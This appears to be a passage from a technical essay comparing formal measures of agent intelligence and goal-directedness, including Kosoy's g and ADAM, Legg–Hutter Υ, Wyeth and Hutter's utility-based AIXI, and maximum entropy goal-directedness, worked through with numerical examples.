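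If we count only length, the search policy takes 60 bits and the goal 50, so this goal supports a g of at most 10. At first Kosoy concluded that a measure based on length alone could not work, because the phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describes the policy and is only a constant number of bits longer than the descriptions of U and ζ.

Kosoy then corrected this. The argument works only if some program can find the optimal policy, and no program can when the prior is ξ, which is not computable. K can therefore replace C after all, which gives the unbounded version of g. In this version AIXI has infinite g, because no computable policy does as well as AIXI under ξ.

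A computable policy can also have a large g if it stores facts that no short program can compute. One source of such facts is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program chosen by coin flips halts. Its first n bits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. A policy that stores more of these bits can approximate ξ more closely, but each stored bit adds one bit to the policy's length.

### Optimization power

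Kosoy noted that, for a fixed prior and utility function, g is essentially what Yudkowsky called optimization power. Yudkowsky's measure starts from the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one an agent achieved. The logarithm of the inverse of that fraction is the optimization power in bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good, the agent has exerted about 20 bits. Kosoy's version treats the policy as the outcome and weights each policy by 2 to the power of minus its complexity.

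This suggests replacing the shortest equally good policy with the probability that a random policy does equally well. Kosoy did so in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (November 2021), a theory in which the agent is part of the world it reasons about. There, for a fixed prior and a fixed measure of loss,

g = −log Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the agent).

The two versions can differ. Suppose coin flips produce the random policies, and 1,024 30-bit programs do as well as the agent. The version based on the shortest program gives 30, but the programs have a combined probability of 2^(−20), so the probability version gives 20. The probability version also has no counterpart to AIXI. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* does not define g for uncomputable agents, although Kosoy expected that agents with any finite g would exist once the theory allowed endless histories.

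In 2022 Kosoy used the formula to infer goals. According to *PreDCA*, another author's summary of a talk by Kosoy, the probability that an agent has the utility function U is proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), with g calculated for that U. If an agent has a g of 300 for a 100-bit goal and 340 for a 150-bit goal, the exponents are 200 and 190, so the first goal is 1,024 times as probable. The penalty K(U) excludes explanations in which an object, such as a table, is very good at being exactly what it is. Kosoy later called this probability formula a best guess after a short time thinking, and was far from confident in it.

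### Random actions with a high g

In the 2020 definition, the penalty for the prior is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(ξ‖ζ), the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from ξ with a code designed for ζ. To apply it to environments, Kosoy writes ξ and ζ as mixtures of the same components and takes the smallest possible divergence between the two sets of weights. The penalty was meant to measure the complexity of ζ and exclude dogmatic priors.

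It does not keep them out. Take a table of 1,000 actions chosen by coin flips. Let U be 1 if the agent sees a light in cycle 1,000 and 0 otherwise, which might take 25 bits to describe. Let ν be an environment that shows the light only if all 1,000 actions matched the table, and let

ζ = 0.1 · ξ + 0.9 · ν.

Here ζ gives ξ a weight of 0.1 and ν a weight of 0.9, while ξ has weights of 1 and 0 on the same components. The divergence is therefore log₂(1/0.1), and the charge is at most about 3.3 bits. A table of a million actions would have the same charge, because the divergence depends on the weight left for ξ, not on how complicated ν is.

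An agent that follows the table has an expected utility of at least 0.9, while a deterministic policy that departs from it in ν has at most 0.1. Every deterministic policy that does as well as the table must therefore contain it, which takes about 1,000 bits. A randomised policy that does as well must follow the table almost always. The table's g is then about 1,000 − 25 − 3, or roughly 970.

So a policy that follows a list of coin flips gets a g close to the list's length. If the list is endless, g can be infinite. Suppose ν keeps the light on until the agent departs from the list, and U counts the cycles before the light first goes out, giving later cycles less weight. At every step, departing loses more in ν than it could gain in ξ, and no program contains the whole list. Kosoy had expected to prove that high intelligence is rare among policies produced by a computable random process,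 but tossing a coin for every action is a counterexample under the 2020 definition as written.

### The 2023 definition

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, introduced a version with a different charge, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. Priors now have to come from universal machines. If ξ_M is the universal mixture of machine M, then

g(π) = sup{U, M} [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

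The minimum is taken over policies π′ whose expected utility under ξ_M is at least that of π. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both the goal and the machine, and all lengths are measured on a fixed machine M₀. The supremum selects the most favourable interpretation of the agent. Sunehag and Hutter had written that any agent is super-intelligent on some machine, and ADAM penalises an interpretation for the complexity of the machine it uses.

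This penalty keeps the random table from scoring high. A program given a machine that puts 90% of its weight on ν could recover the table by searching for the actions that make the light likely. The description of U and M must therefore contain about as much information as the table. The interpretation takes about 1,000 bits to describe and explains about 1,000 bits of behaviour, so the table gains almost nothing from it. It is still an open question whether the penalty is large enough in all such cases. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that the average g of policies drawn from a random process is at most about the complexity of the process.

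Four properties are easy to check, according to Kosoy:

- AIXI has an infinite g.
- A computable policy has a g of at most about K(π), so g roughly counts how many bits of the policy's description contribute to its agency.
- There are computable policies with arbitrarily large g whose g is close to their own complexity.
- Changing M₀ changes g by at most a constant.

A policy that runs on a finite state machine with 100 states, two possible observations and two actions has a table of 200 entries, each with 200 possible values. The table takes about 1,530 bits, so the policy's g can't be much higher than that, but nobody knows whether any such policy comes close. It is also unknown whether replacing the shortest policy with the probability of a random one changes ADAM by more than a constant.

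The versions differ in what they leave free, which turns out to matter for their dependence on the machine.

| Version | Basis of g | Prior | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, bounded | Program length and computing costs | Free, charged by divergence | Free, charged |
| 2020, unbounded | Program length | Free, charged by divergence | Free, charged |
| November 2021, physicalist | Probability of a random policy | Fixed | Fixed |
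| 2022, for inferring goals | Probability of a random policy | Supplied by the observer | Free, charged |
| 2023, ADAM | Program length | Free, charged through its machine | Free, charged |
| 2023, semidescriptive | Program length | Fixed | Free, charged |

### How far g moves between machines

Kosoy presented invariance as the main advantage of g over Legg and Hutter's measure. On some machines, AIXI has the highest Υ but keeps taking the same action because it expects any other to lead to hell. By contrast, g changes by at most a constant between machines, as K does, and whether a policy has infinite g does not depend on the machine.

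For ADAM, this follows from the invariance theorem. Suppose complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits. For each choice of U and M, the length of the shortest equally good policy changes by at most c, and so does K(U, M). Their difference changes by at most 2c, and so does the supremum. The priors cause no further change, because the supremum already covers every machine M.

The constant can still be larger than an agent's g. If c is 10, each agent's g can shift by up to 20 bits, so the order of two agents is guaranteed to stay the same only if their g values differ by more than 40 bits. Such gaps exist because g has no upper limit.

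A contrived reference machine can change any finite g almost arbitrarily. For example, suppose a 500-bit policy has a g of 300, and a new machine prints this policy when its program starts with 0 and otherwise runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine. On the new machine, the policy has a complexity of 1 bit, so its g is at most 1.

A different reference machine can give the idle policy a high g. Suppose the one-bit program 1 describes the goal "never act" together with an ordinary prior, and every other useful program starts with 1,000 zeros. Every program for a policy is then at least 1,000 bits long, but the goal and prior take only 1 bit, so doing nothing has a g of about 1,000. Hibbard used the same kind of machine in an argument against Υ.

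These examples show that a finite g is only as objective as K. They are consistent with the theorem, because c is about 500 for the first machine and at least 1,000 for the second. Invariance alone is not evidence that a quantity measures intelligence. K(π) is also invariant, so a table of random actions keeps its high complexity on every machine, up to a constant.

The claim about infinite g is correct for ADAM, since a finite shift can't make an infinite number finite. No choice of M₀ can therefore remove the distinction between finite and infinite g, but this distinction only separates uncomputable policies from the rest. Infinite g is also a poor guide to what an agent achieves in any given period. Suppose an agent rests for a billion cycles and then acts as AIXI would. Let U be 0 if the agent acts during the rest period, and otherwise the discounted reward collected afterwards. Specifying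 this goal takes only about 30 bits more than specifying an ordinary one, because it includes the number one billion. No computable policy achieves the goal as well as this agent does, so the agent has an infinite g.

### When the prior is fixed

Invariance fails if both the prior and the goal are fixed, as in the 2021 version. Suppose the goal is reward and the prior is dogmatic, with ε = 0.1 and hell for any agent that stops idling. The idle policy has a value of 0.3, and coin flips produce it with probability 1/32. An agent that acts in the first cycle has a value of at most 0.09. At least one random policy in 32 does better, so the agent's g is at most 5 bits. Under an ordinary prior, the same agent might have a g in the hundreds.

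The 2023 semidescriptive version, g₀, fixes the prior but leaves the utility function free. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that g₀ is not, strictly speaking, approximately invariant. But it is if the prior stays the same and only the machine used to measure K(π′) and K(U) changes.

The freedom to choose U can sometimes cancel out a bad prior. The same dogmatic prior gives weight 10/11 to the environment with hell and 1/11 to ξ. Suppose U multiplies each reward by 1/11 while the agent is still idling and counts later rewards in full. Suppose also that idling in the earlier bandit pulls the left arm, which pays 0.3, and that the right arm pays 0.9. Staying is then worth 0.3/11, or about 0.03, and leaving is worth 0.9/11, or about 0.08, so leaving is better by a factor of 3, just as it is without the threat.

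This holds for every policy, because hell gives no reward and so adds nothing to either side. Expected utility under the dogmatic prior is therefore proportional to expected reward under ξ, and an AIXI built on an ordinary machine is optimal for this U. Its g₀ stays infinite on the dogmatic machine. Describing the idle policy and the factor of 11 adds a few bits to U.

The indifference prior has no such simple fix. Under this prior, every policy has the same expected reward during the agent's lifetime of m cycles, so the shortest policy serves that goal as well as any other and the goal supports no g. Some other U might favour the agent, but to cancel the prior exactly, it would have to compute the ratio between two universal mixtures, which no program can do in general. ADAM avoids the problem by letting the interpreter choose an ordinary machine and count the length of its description once.

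Another way to exclude contrived goals is to choose the candidates in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that works with a known utility function or a given class of them. The measure is based on maximum entropy methods from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Anyone who applies it to a class of utility functions has to decide which ones to include.

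### Short programs that search for a long time

A reader of the 2023 agenda objected that ADAM gives low scores to some of the most capable agents, because an explicit optimiser can be a very short program. Take a program that approximates AIXI for a goal U, and let a number n control how much it computes. Its length is about

K(π) = (length of the general algorithm) + K(U) + K(n).

A huge n can have a short description. The Ackermann function A grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, yet setting n = A(k, k) takes only about log₂ k bits more than describing A itself. Suppose the algorithm takes 1,000 bits, including the Ackermann function, and U takes 500. With k = 1,000, the whole policy takes about 1,510 bits, so g can be at most about 1,010 when the policy is interpreted as serving U, however well it performs. Raising k to a million increases the computation enormously but raises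 this limit by only 10 bits.

Some other goal might support a higher g, so the argument needs another step. If the other goal is at most 1,000 bits shorter than U, subtracting its length from 1,510 leaves at most 2,010. If it is more than 1,000 bits shorter, one can aim the same algorithm at it instead. Assuming the redirected program serves that goal at least as well as the original did, g is at most 1,010. The reader acknowledged that this assumption may have exceptions and the argument is not a proof.

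By this reasoning, an agent can raise its ADAM score by storing information that no short program can derive, but gains almost nothing from search. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had made a similar complaint about *Measuring Optimization Power*, whose formula omits the number of trials an optimiser needs. Yudkowsky's own example was Deep Blue, whose programmers optimised once, while the machine has to optimise each game of chess separately.

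Kosoy agreed that the problem was important and said that unbounded ADAM could only be a toy model. A realistic version would also account for computation, for instance by using the complexity C from 2020 or a universal prior that considers computational resources. Under C, running for A(k, k) steps adds log₂ A(k, k) bits to a program's complexity, which is an enormous number. Wasting time would not raise an agent's g, because the definition uses the least complex policy that does as well. In the puzzle, an agent that searched through all 2^200 strings would be credited with 208 bits, the complexity of a policy that stores the answer.

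However, penalizing computation weakens the invariance claim, because machines differ in speed as well as in program length. If one machine needs t² steps to simulate t steps of another, a search of 2^200 steps becomes one of 2^400, and its penalty rises from 200 bits to 400. For a search of 2^1000 steps, the penalty rises by 1,000 bits. No constant bounds the increase in every case unless we allow only machines that simulate each other with a limited slowdown. The weights on time and memory are also new choices, though Kosoy expected that raising them would lower g by at most a constant.

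### Does a high g determine the goal?

Kosoy also hoped that one could infer what an agent is trying to do if its g is high enough. Kosoy's first conjecture, from 2020, was that if a policy has a high enough g for two different pairs of utility function and prior, then a policy that is optimal for one pair is nearly optimal for the other. Kosoy proposed this against Stuart Armstrong's thesis that an agent's preferences cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. In the discussion that followed, Kosoy came to think the formal statement was false, though some other version might hold.

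One critic replied that even a true version would not recover U, since different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't require identifying U exactly. Copying an agent that is already optimal would achieve this, but the interesting case is one where the agent has limited computing power and the assistant has more.

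The 2023 conjecture was simpler and used a fixed prior. Under this conjecture, if a policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, then near every possible history U₂ must equal U₁ multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

A reader posting as Frank_R raised two objections. One was that applying an increasing function to U, such as squaring it, leaves the best outcome unchanged. Kosoy rejected this objection because such a function can change the best choice under uncertainty. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.5 is better than a 40% chance of 1 and otherwise 0, but squaring lowers the guaranteed utility to 0.25 and leaves the gamble's expected utility at 0.4, which makes the gamble the better choice.

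The other objection was that in Go, giving some bizarre position a utility of −1.01 instead of −1 should not change the winning strategy. Kosoy accepted this and gave a counterexample. Let U₂ equal U₁ except after some action that the optimal policy never takes, where U₂ is 0. The policy remains optimal because U₂ only makes a rejected option worse, but the two functions are no longer related in the required way.

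Another commenter argued that the conjecture fails even if U depends only on observations, not directly on actions. Suppose two goals both reward a long unbroken run of the same observation at the start, and a run of length n has a utility of 1 − 2^(−n) under one and 1 − 3^(−n) under the other. If always taking the same action is the best way to prolong the run, that policy is optimal for both goals, yet no rescaling turns one into the other. This policy is very short, though, so its g is small. The commenter suspected that the problem also occurs for policies with an infinite g₀ but had no example.

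Inferring an agent's utility function from its behaviour is harder when its prior is unknown too. An agent that believes that leaving the idle policy leads to hell, but values rewards after leaving 11 times as much, behaves exactly like an agent with an ordinary prior that values all rewards equally, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore suggests trying to recover the product of utility and prior instead of each separately. It now states that the conjecture is false as written but that other versions might be true. Kosoy has since described the aim as proving that a large g makes the long-run behaviour of the utility function nearly unambiguous.

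Paul Christiano raised a further difficulty about real agents in an exchange with Kosoy about an early form of the idea. If a committee's decisions are efficient, meaning that no alternative would be better for some members and worse for none, then the committee acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and one can hope to infer that sum. Christiano objected that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise, so its decisions may not reflect what its members would settle on after further discussion. Kosoy replied that one could model such failures as limited computing power combined with mistaken beliefs about logical facts, and infer these together with the committee's goal.

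Even a successful theorem might be hard to use. If an agent has an infinite g₀, no policy could serve its goal better, so an assistant that inferred the goal perfectly could outperform the agent only with better information or more ways to act. An agent with a finite g leaves room for improvement, but the inferred goal may be slightly wrong, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that this error could cancel out all the gains from better optimisation.

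## 2024–2026: measuring agents that do not pursue reward

Υ counts only reward. The AI theorist Jessica Taylor objects that this makes a capable agent look unintelligent if it pursues something else. An agent that turns everything it can reach into paperclips may plan very well and still earn little reward. Any score built on one fixed utility function, such as the number of staples made, would have the same fault.

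### Goals that serve almost any purpose

As a rough alternative, Taylor defines intelligence by how well an agent achieves convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any further purpose. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both want energy, and both might harness the nuclear energy of stars. The definition keeps Hutter's idea of testing an agent across many environments, so that an agent with good strategies is not marked down for bad luck.

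Testing across many environments requires weights for them, and Taylor's proposal doesn't supply any. The proposal also needs weights for purposes, to define "almost any purpose". Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with three rooms, and an agent can end up in only one of the four. If each room is equally likely to be the one an agent wants most, the hall is the better choice for three purposes out of four. If 90% of the weight is on purposes that favour the single room, the first door becomes the convergent choice. Weighting purposes by program length would make the result depend on the reference machine again.

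The score still depends partly on what the agent wants. Taylor notes that an agent whose goal is to die as fast as possible would fail to gather resources, however skilfully it pursued that goal. A very impatient agent would also score low, because it would take small gains now instead of building up energy for later.

A commenter objected that instrumental goals exist only in tasks with several turns, whereas a measure of intelligence should apply to any task. An agent that answers one question and then stops gains nothing by collecting energy first. Taylor replied that the important cases, such as inventing a technology, take many turns, and that a more general definition might cover the rest, though its form was less clear. Scoring single answers by accuracy would bring back the original problem, because a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would look ignorant. Yet an agent that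 gets all of 100 true-or-false questions wrong must know the answers about as well as one that gets them all right, because guessing would produce each result with probability 2^(−100).

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to measure how wide a range of goals a system can reach. But a paperclip maximiser will never steer towards a world without paperclips, so its range looks narrow. The suggestion works only if one can replace the agent's goal without changing the rest of the agent.

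### AIXI with a utility function

For AIXI, this separation is possible. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each whole history h. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility in the universal mixture:

V(π, ξ, u) = E[u(h)], where h is the history that results when π acts in ξ.

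Rewards become optional because the utility function u can depend on observations and actions alone. For a paperclip maximiser, u could be the discounted number of paperclips the agent observes.

Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Continuity means that a long enough opening segment of any history determines the history's utility to within any chosen margin. A discounted count of paperclips is continuous if the number per cycle is bounded, because late cycles then add almost nothing.

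A goal that fails the condition may have no best policy. Suppose an agent can collect a single payment, worth 1 − 1/t in cycle t. Waiting one more cycle always increases the payment, but an agent that never collects gets nothing.

The new utility functions also raise the question of how to interpret environments whose probabilities add up to less than 1, which AIXI's use of rewards had obscured. If the missing probability is treated as a chance of death, u must also cover histories that end. It can instead be treated as ignorance about what comes next, in which case Wyeth and Hutter consider a pessimistic rule that assumes the worst continuation allowed by the agent's set of possible histories.

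They give an example of a perilous environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction ("death") before the reward arrives. If the reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t), always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if death means no further reward. Under the pessimistic rule it is worth 4/3, because the rule assumes the worst possible continuation after death, and the smallest reward in this environment is 1 per cycle. Action 1 is therefore better under the first reading, and action 2 under the second. The two readings agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, which is why the standard definition of AIXI could leave the matter open.

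Changing the utility function does not remove the dependence on the reference machine. Wyeth and Hutter keep the mixture with its weights of 2^(−K), and the dogmatic prior still works against any goal that an environment can frustrate. For example, a paperclip maximiser with two presses may never try the better one, because a bad prior makes it almost sure that touching that press would destroy all paperclips. Only a goal that depends solely on the agent's own actions, such as entering a certain 200-bit string, avoids this problem, because the same actions give the same utility in every environment that doesn't end.

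One could put u into the formula for Υ and rank agents by the expected number of paperclips they make. That would treat the paperclip maximiser fairly, but the tester would already have to know its goal.

### Goal-directedness without a universal machine

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that requires no universal machine. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random.

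A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, since agents differ in skill. MEG therefore considers a whole family of predictions. For each level of expected utility, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β · expected utility of a). A large β describes a skilled agent, β = 0 a random one, and a negative β an agent that avoids what U rewards. The score uses the β that predicts best:

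MEG(π, U) = max{β} E[Σ (log₂ p_β(action taken) − log₂(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions.

In the main example, a mouse can see whether cheese lies to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β predicts exactly that frequency. The mouse's MEG is 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always gets the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random. (The paper's figures, 0.19 and 0.69, use natural logarithms.) A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such an agent a negative score instead.

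MEG does not need a reference machine, but it does require running different policies in the agent's environment, since records of past behaviour are not enough. It also requires choosing which variables the goal may refer to. If these include the agent's own actions and the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its goal can be defined as doing exactly what it does. Kosoy's g penalises such contrived goals for their length, while MEG excludes them through the choice of variables. If the chosen variables leave out what the agent actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

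MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world with a cliff and a goal square. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, which made it easier to reach by accident. The score for the true goal then fell, even though the policy remained optimal. When they let the method search for a utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour better than the true goal did.

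MEG grows with the amount of behaviour observed, whereas g depends on how hard the behaviour is to describe. A mouse that finds the cheese in 1,000 trials has a MEG of 1,000 bits. If a 50-bit program can find the cheese by following its smell, the mouse's g is at most about 50 bits, however many trials it completes.

### Objections to MEG and a later alternative

Two papers from 2025 addressed the problem without applying MEG to new systems. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one only quantifies how well a chosen model fits the system.

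Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weak objections to MEG. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so that seeking the hole looks the same as wandering. If every action has the same expected utility, the goal predicts only random behaviour, and MEG is 0. In the similar case of a grid without cheese, they reply that 0 is then the highest score any behaviour could get. They are right that the score doesn't distinguish an indifferent mouse from a frustrated one, but MEG measures evidence of a goal, and the mouse's behaviour provides none in these cases.

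Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want any cheese or only this particular piece. If the grid always contains the same piece, both goals predict the same movements and get the same MEG. g favors the goal with the shorter description, so if "any cheese" takes 30 bits and "this piece" takes 45, it favors the broader goal by 15 bits. But a new reference machine that shifts each complexity by up to 10 bits could change the gap by up to 20 and reverse that preference, so g settles the question only when the gap is larger than that.

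Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If both compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the other is reasoning the same way. MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it. Game theory offers methods for the two-mouse case, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, which separates ability from effort. It estimates an agent's relevant skills, such as how accurately it can measure a block, and uses them to work out how well the agent could do at a larger task, such as building a tower. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did only as well as chance. Suppose an agent acting at random would build a 20 cm tower, and the agent being tested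 could build a 60 cm tower but builds one of 50 cm. Its score is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. An agent that deliberately builds the lowest tower scores below 0. The tester chooses the task, so the score shows whether an agent is trying to do what the tester wants, but not what else it may be trying to do.

### Five agents under Υ and g

This comparison of Υ with g assumes that the reference machine treats reward and punishment symmetrically, that environments never end, and that an ordinary AIXI scores 0.8. It uses Kosoy's 2023 version of g, ADAM, which chooses the most favourable goal and prior for each agent and applies a penalty for describing them.

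| Agent | Υ | g | Goal that supports this g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.5 | A few bits at most, if Kosoy's conjecture holds | None in particular |
| Perfect reward minimiser | 0.2, the lowest possible | Infinite | As little reward as possible |
| Perfect paperclip maximiser | 0.5 | Infinite | Paperclips |
| AIXI with a dogmatic prior for idleness | About 0.5 | Infinite | Reward, given its own prior |
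| Table of AIXI's first 135 actions | At least 0.799 | Finite | Reward |

**The reward minimiser** has the lowest possible Υ but succeeds completely at its own goal. In the bandit it has to learn how much reward each arm gives, just as AIXI does, and then it keeps pulling the arm that gives 0.3. On a symmetric machine its score mirrors AIXI's 0.8, so it gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, well below a policy that tosses coins. Its g is infinite because the goal "as little reward as possible" has a short description and, as Leike and Hutter point out, no computable policy reaches the minimum.

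For every environment that rewards paperclips, a symmetric prior contains an equally weighted one that penalises them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser plans with this prior and cares only about the paperclips it observes. Reversing all past rewards would not change its predictions about paperclips, so it would act the same way. It is therefore its own mirror image and scores exactly 1/2, the same as the random policy, which quantifies Taylor's objection.

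On other reference machines, the same kind of agent can get almost any score. A prior can give 99.9% of its weight to environments where the reward equals the number of paperclips. If both the agent and the score use that prior, the expected reward and the expected number of paperclips differ by at most 0.001 for every policy, so the paperclip maximiser comes within 0.002 of the highest score. If paperclips reduce the reward in those environments instead, it comes within 0.002 of the lowest. Its g is infinite in all these cases. A count of paperclips can play the same mathematical role as reward, so no computable policy is as good at maximising it.

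The **dogmatic AIXI** copies the idle policy as long as it expects some reward from idling. The idle policy ignores rewards and scores 1/2, and a suitable prior brings the agent's score arbitrarily close to that. Its g is infinite, although it hardly ever does anything, because no program can compute everything it would do. Suppose one could. Then some computable environment gives no reward while the agent acts as the program predicts, and full reward forever once it does anything else. In this environment, the agent's expected reward from continuing would sink towards zero, while the value of deviating would stay above some fixed positive number, because every universal prior gives the environment positive weight. The agent would therefore eventually deviate from the program's prediction, which contradicts the assumption.

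ADAM can thus describe the idle agent as a perfect reward seeker with strange beliefs that take few bits to specify. Under an ordinary prior, reward would explain its behaviour poorly, because a simple learning program could earn more.

With 135 cycles stored, the table comes within 0.001 of the highest Υ. Its g cannot be much higher than its complexity, and how close g comes to that limit depends on whether a much shorter program could earn as much. The table therefore ranks far above the dogmatic AIXI by Υ but below it by g.

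ADAM applies to deterministic policies, so to apply it to a random policy, one has to fix the coin flips in advance and treat them as an infinite list. Such a list has infinite complexity, but Kosoy conjectures that policies drawn this way have a low g on average. The goals inferred for them may also change with the reference machine. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares the problem to finding the utility function of a rock.

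### What each measure is for

Υ suits a tester who has chosen the objective and wants to know how widely an agent can succeed at it. Apart from the random agent, the agents in Legg and Veness's test were all learning algorithms built to seek reward, so a low score was a fair sign of weakness. A reward minimiser's low Υ still correctly predicts how much reward it will earn, but is wrong as a measure of its ability.

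A goal-relative measure suits an observer who sees an agent's behaviour and wants to know which objective it serves, and how well. ADAM can identify the objectives of the reward minimiser and the paperclip maximiser, but it cannot rank them because it gives both, and the idle AIXI, an infinite score. Comparing two paperclip makers by results requires fixing the goal and a prior, then calculating the expected number of paperclips each would make. The prior then matters as much as it does for reward. If it assigns high enough probability to touching the better press destroying all paperclips, an agent that never tries that press will rank above one that does.
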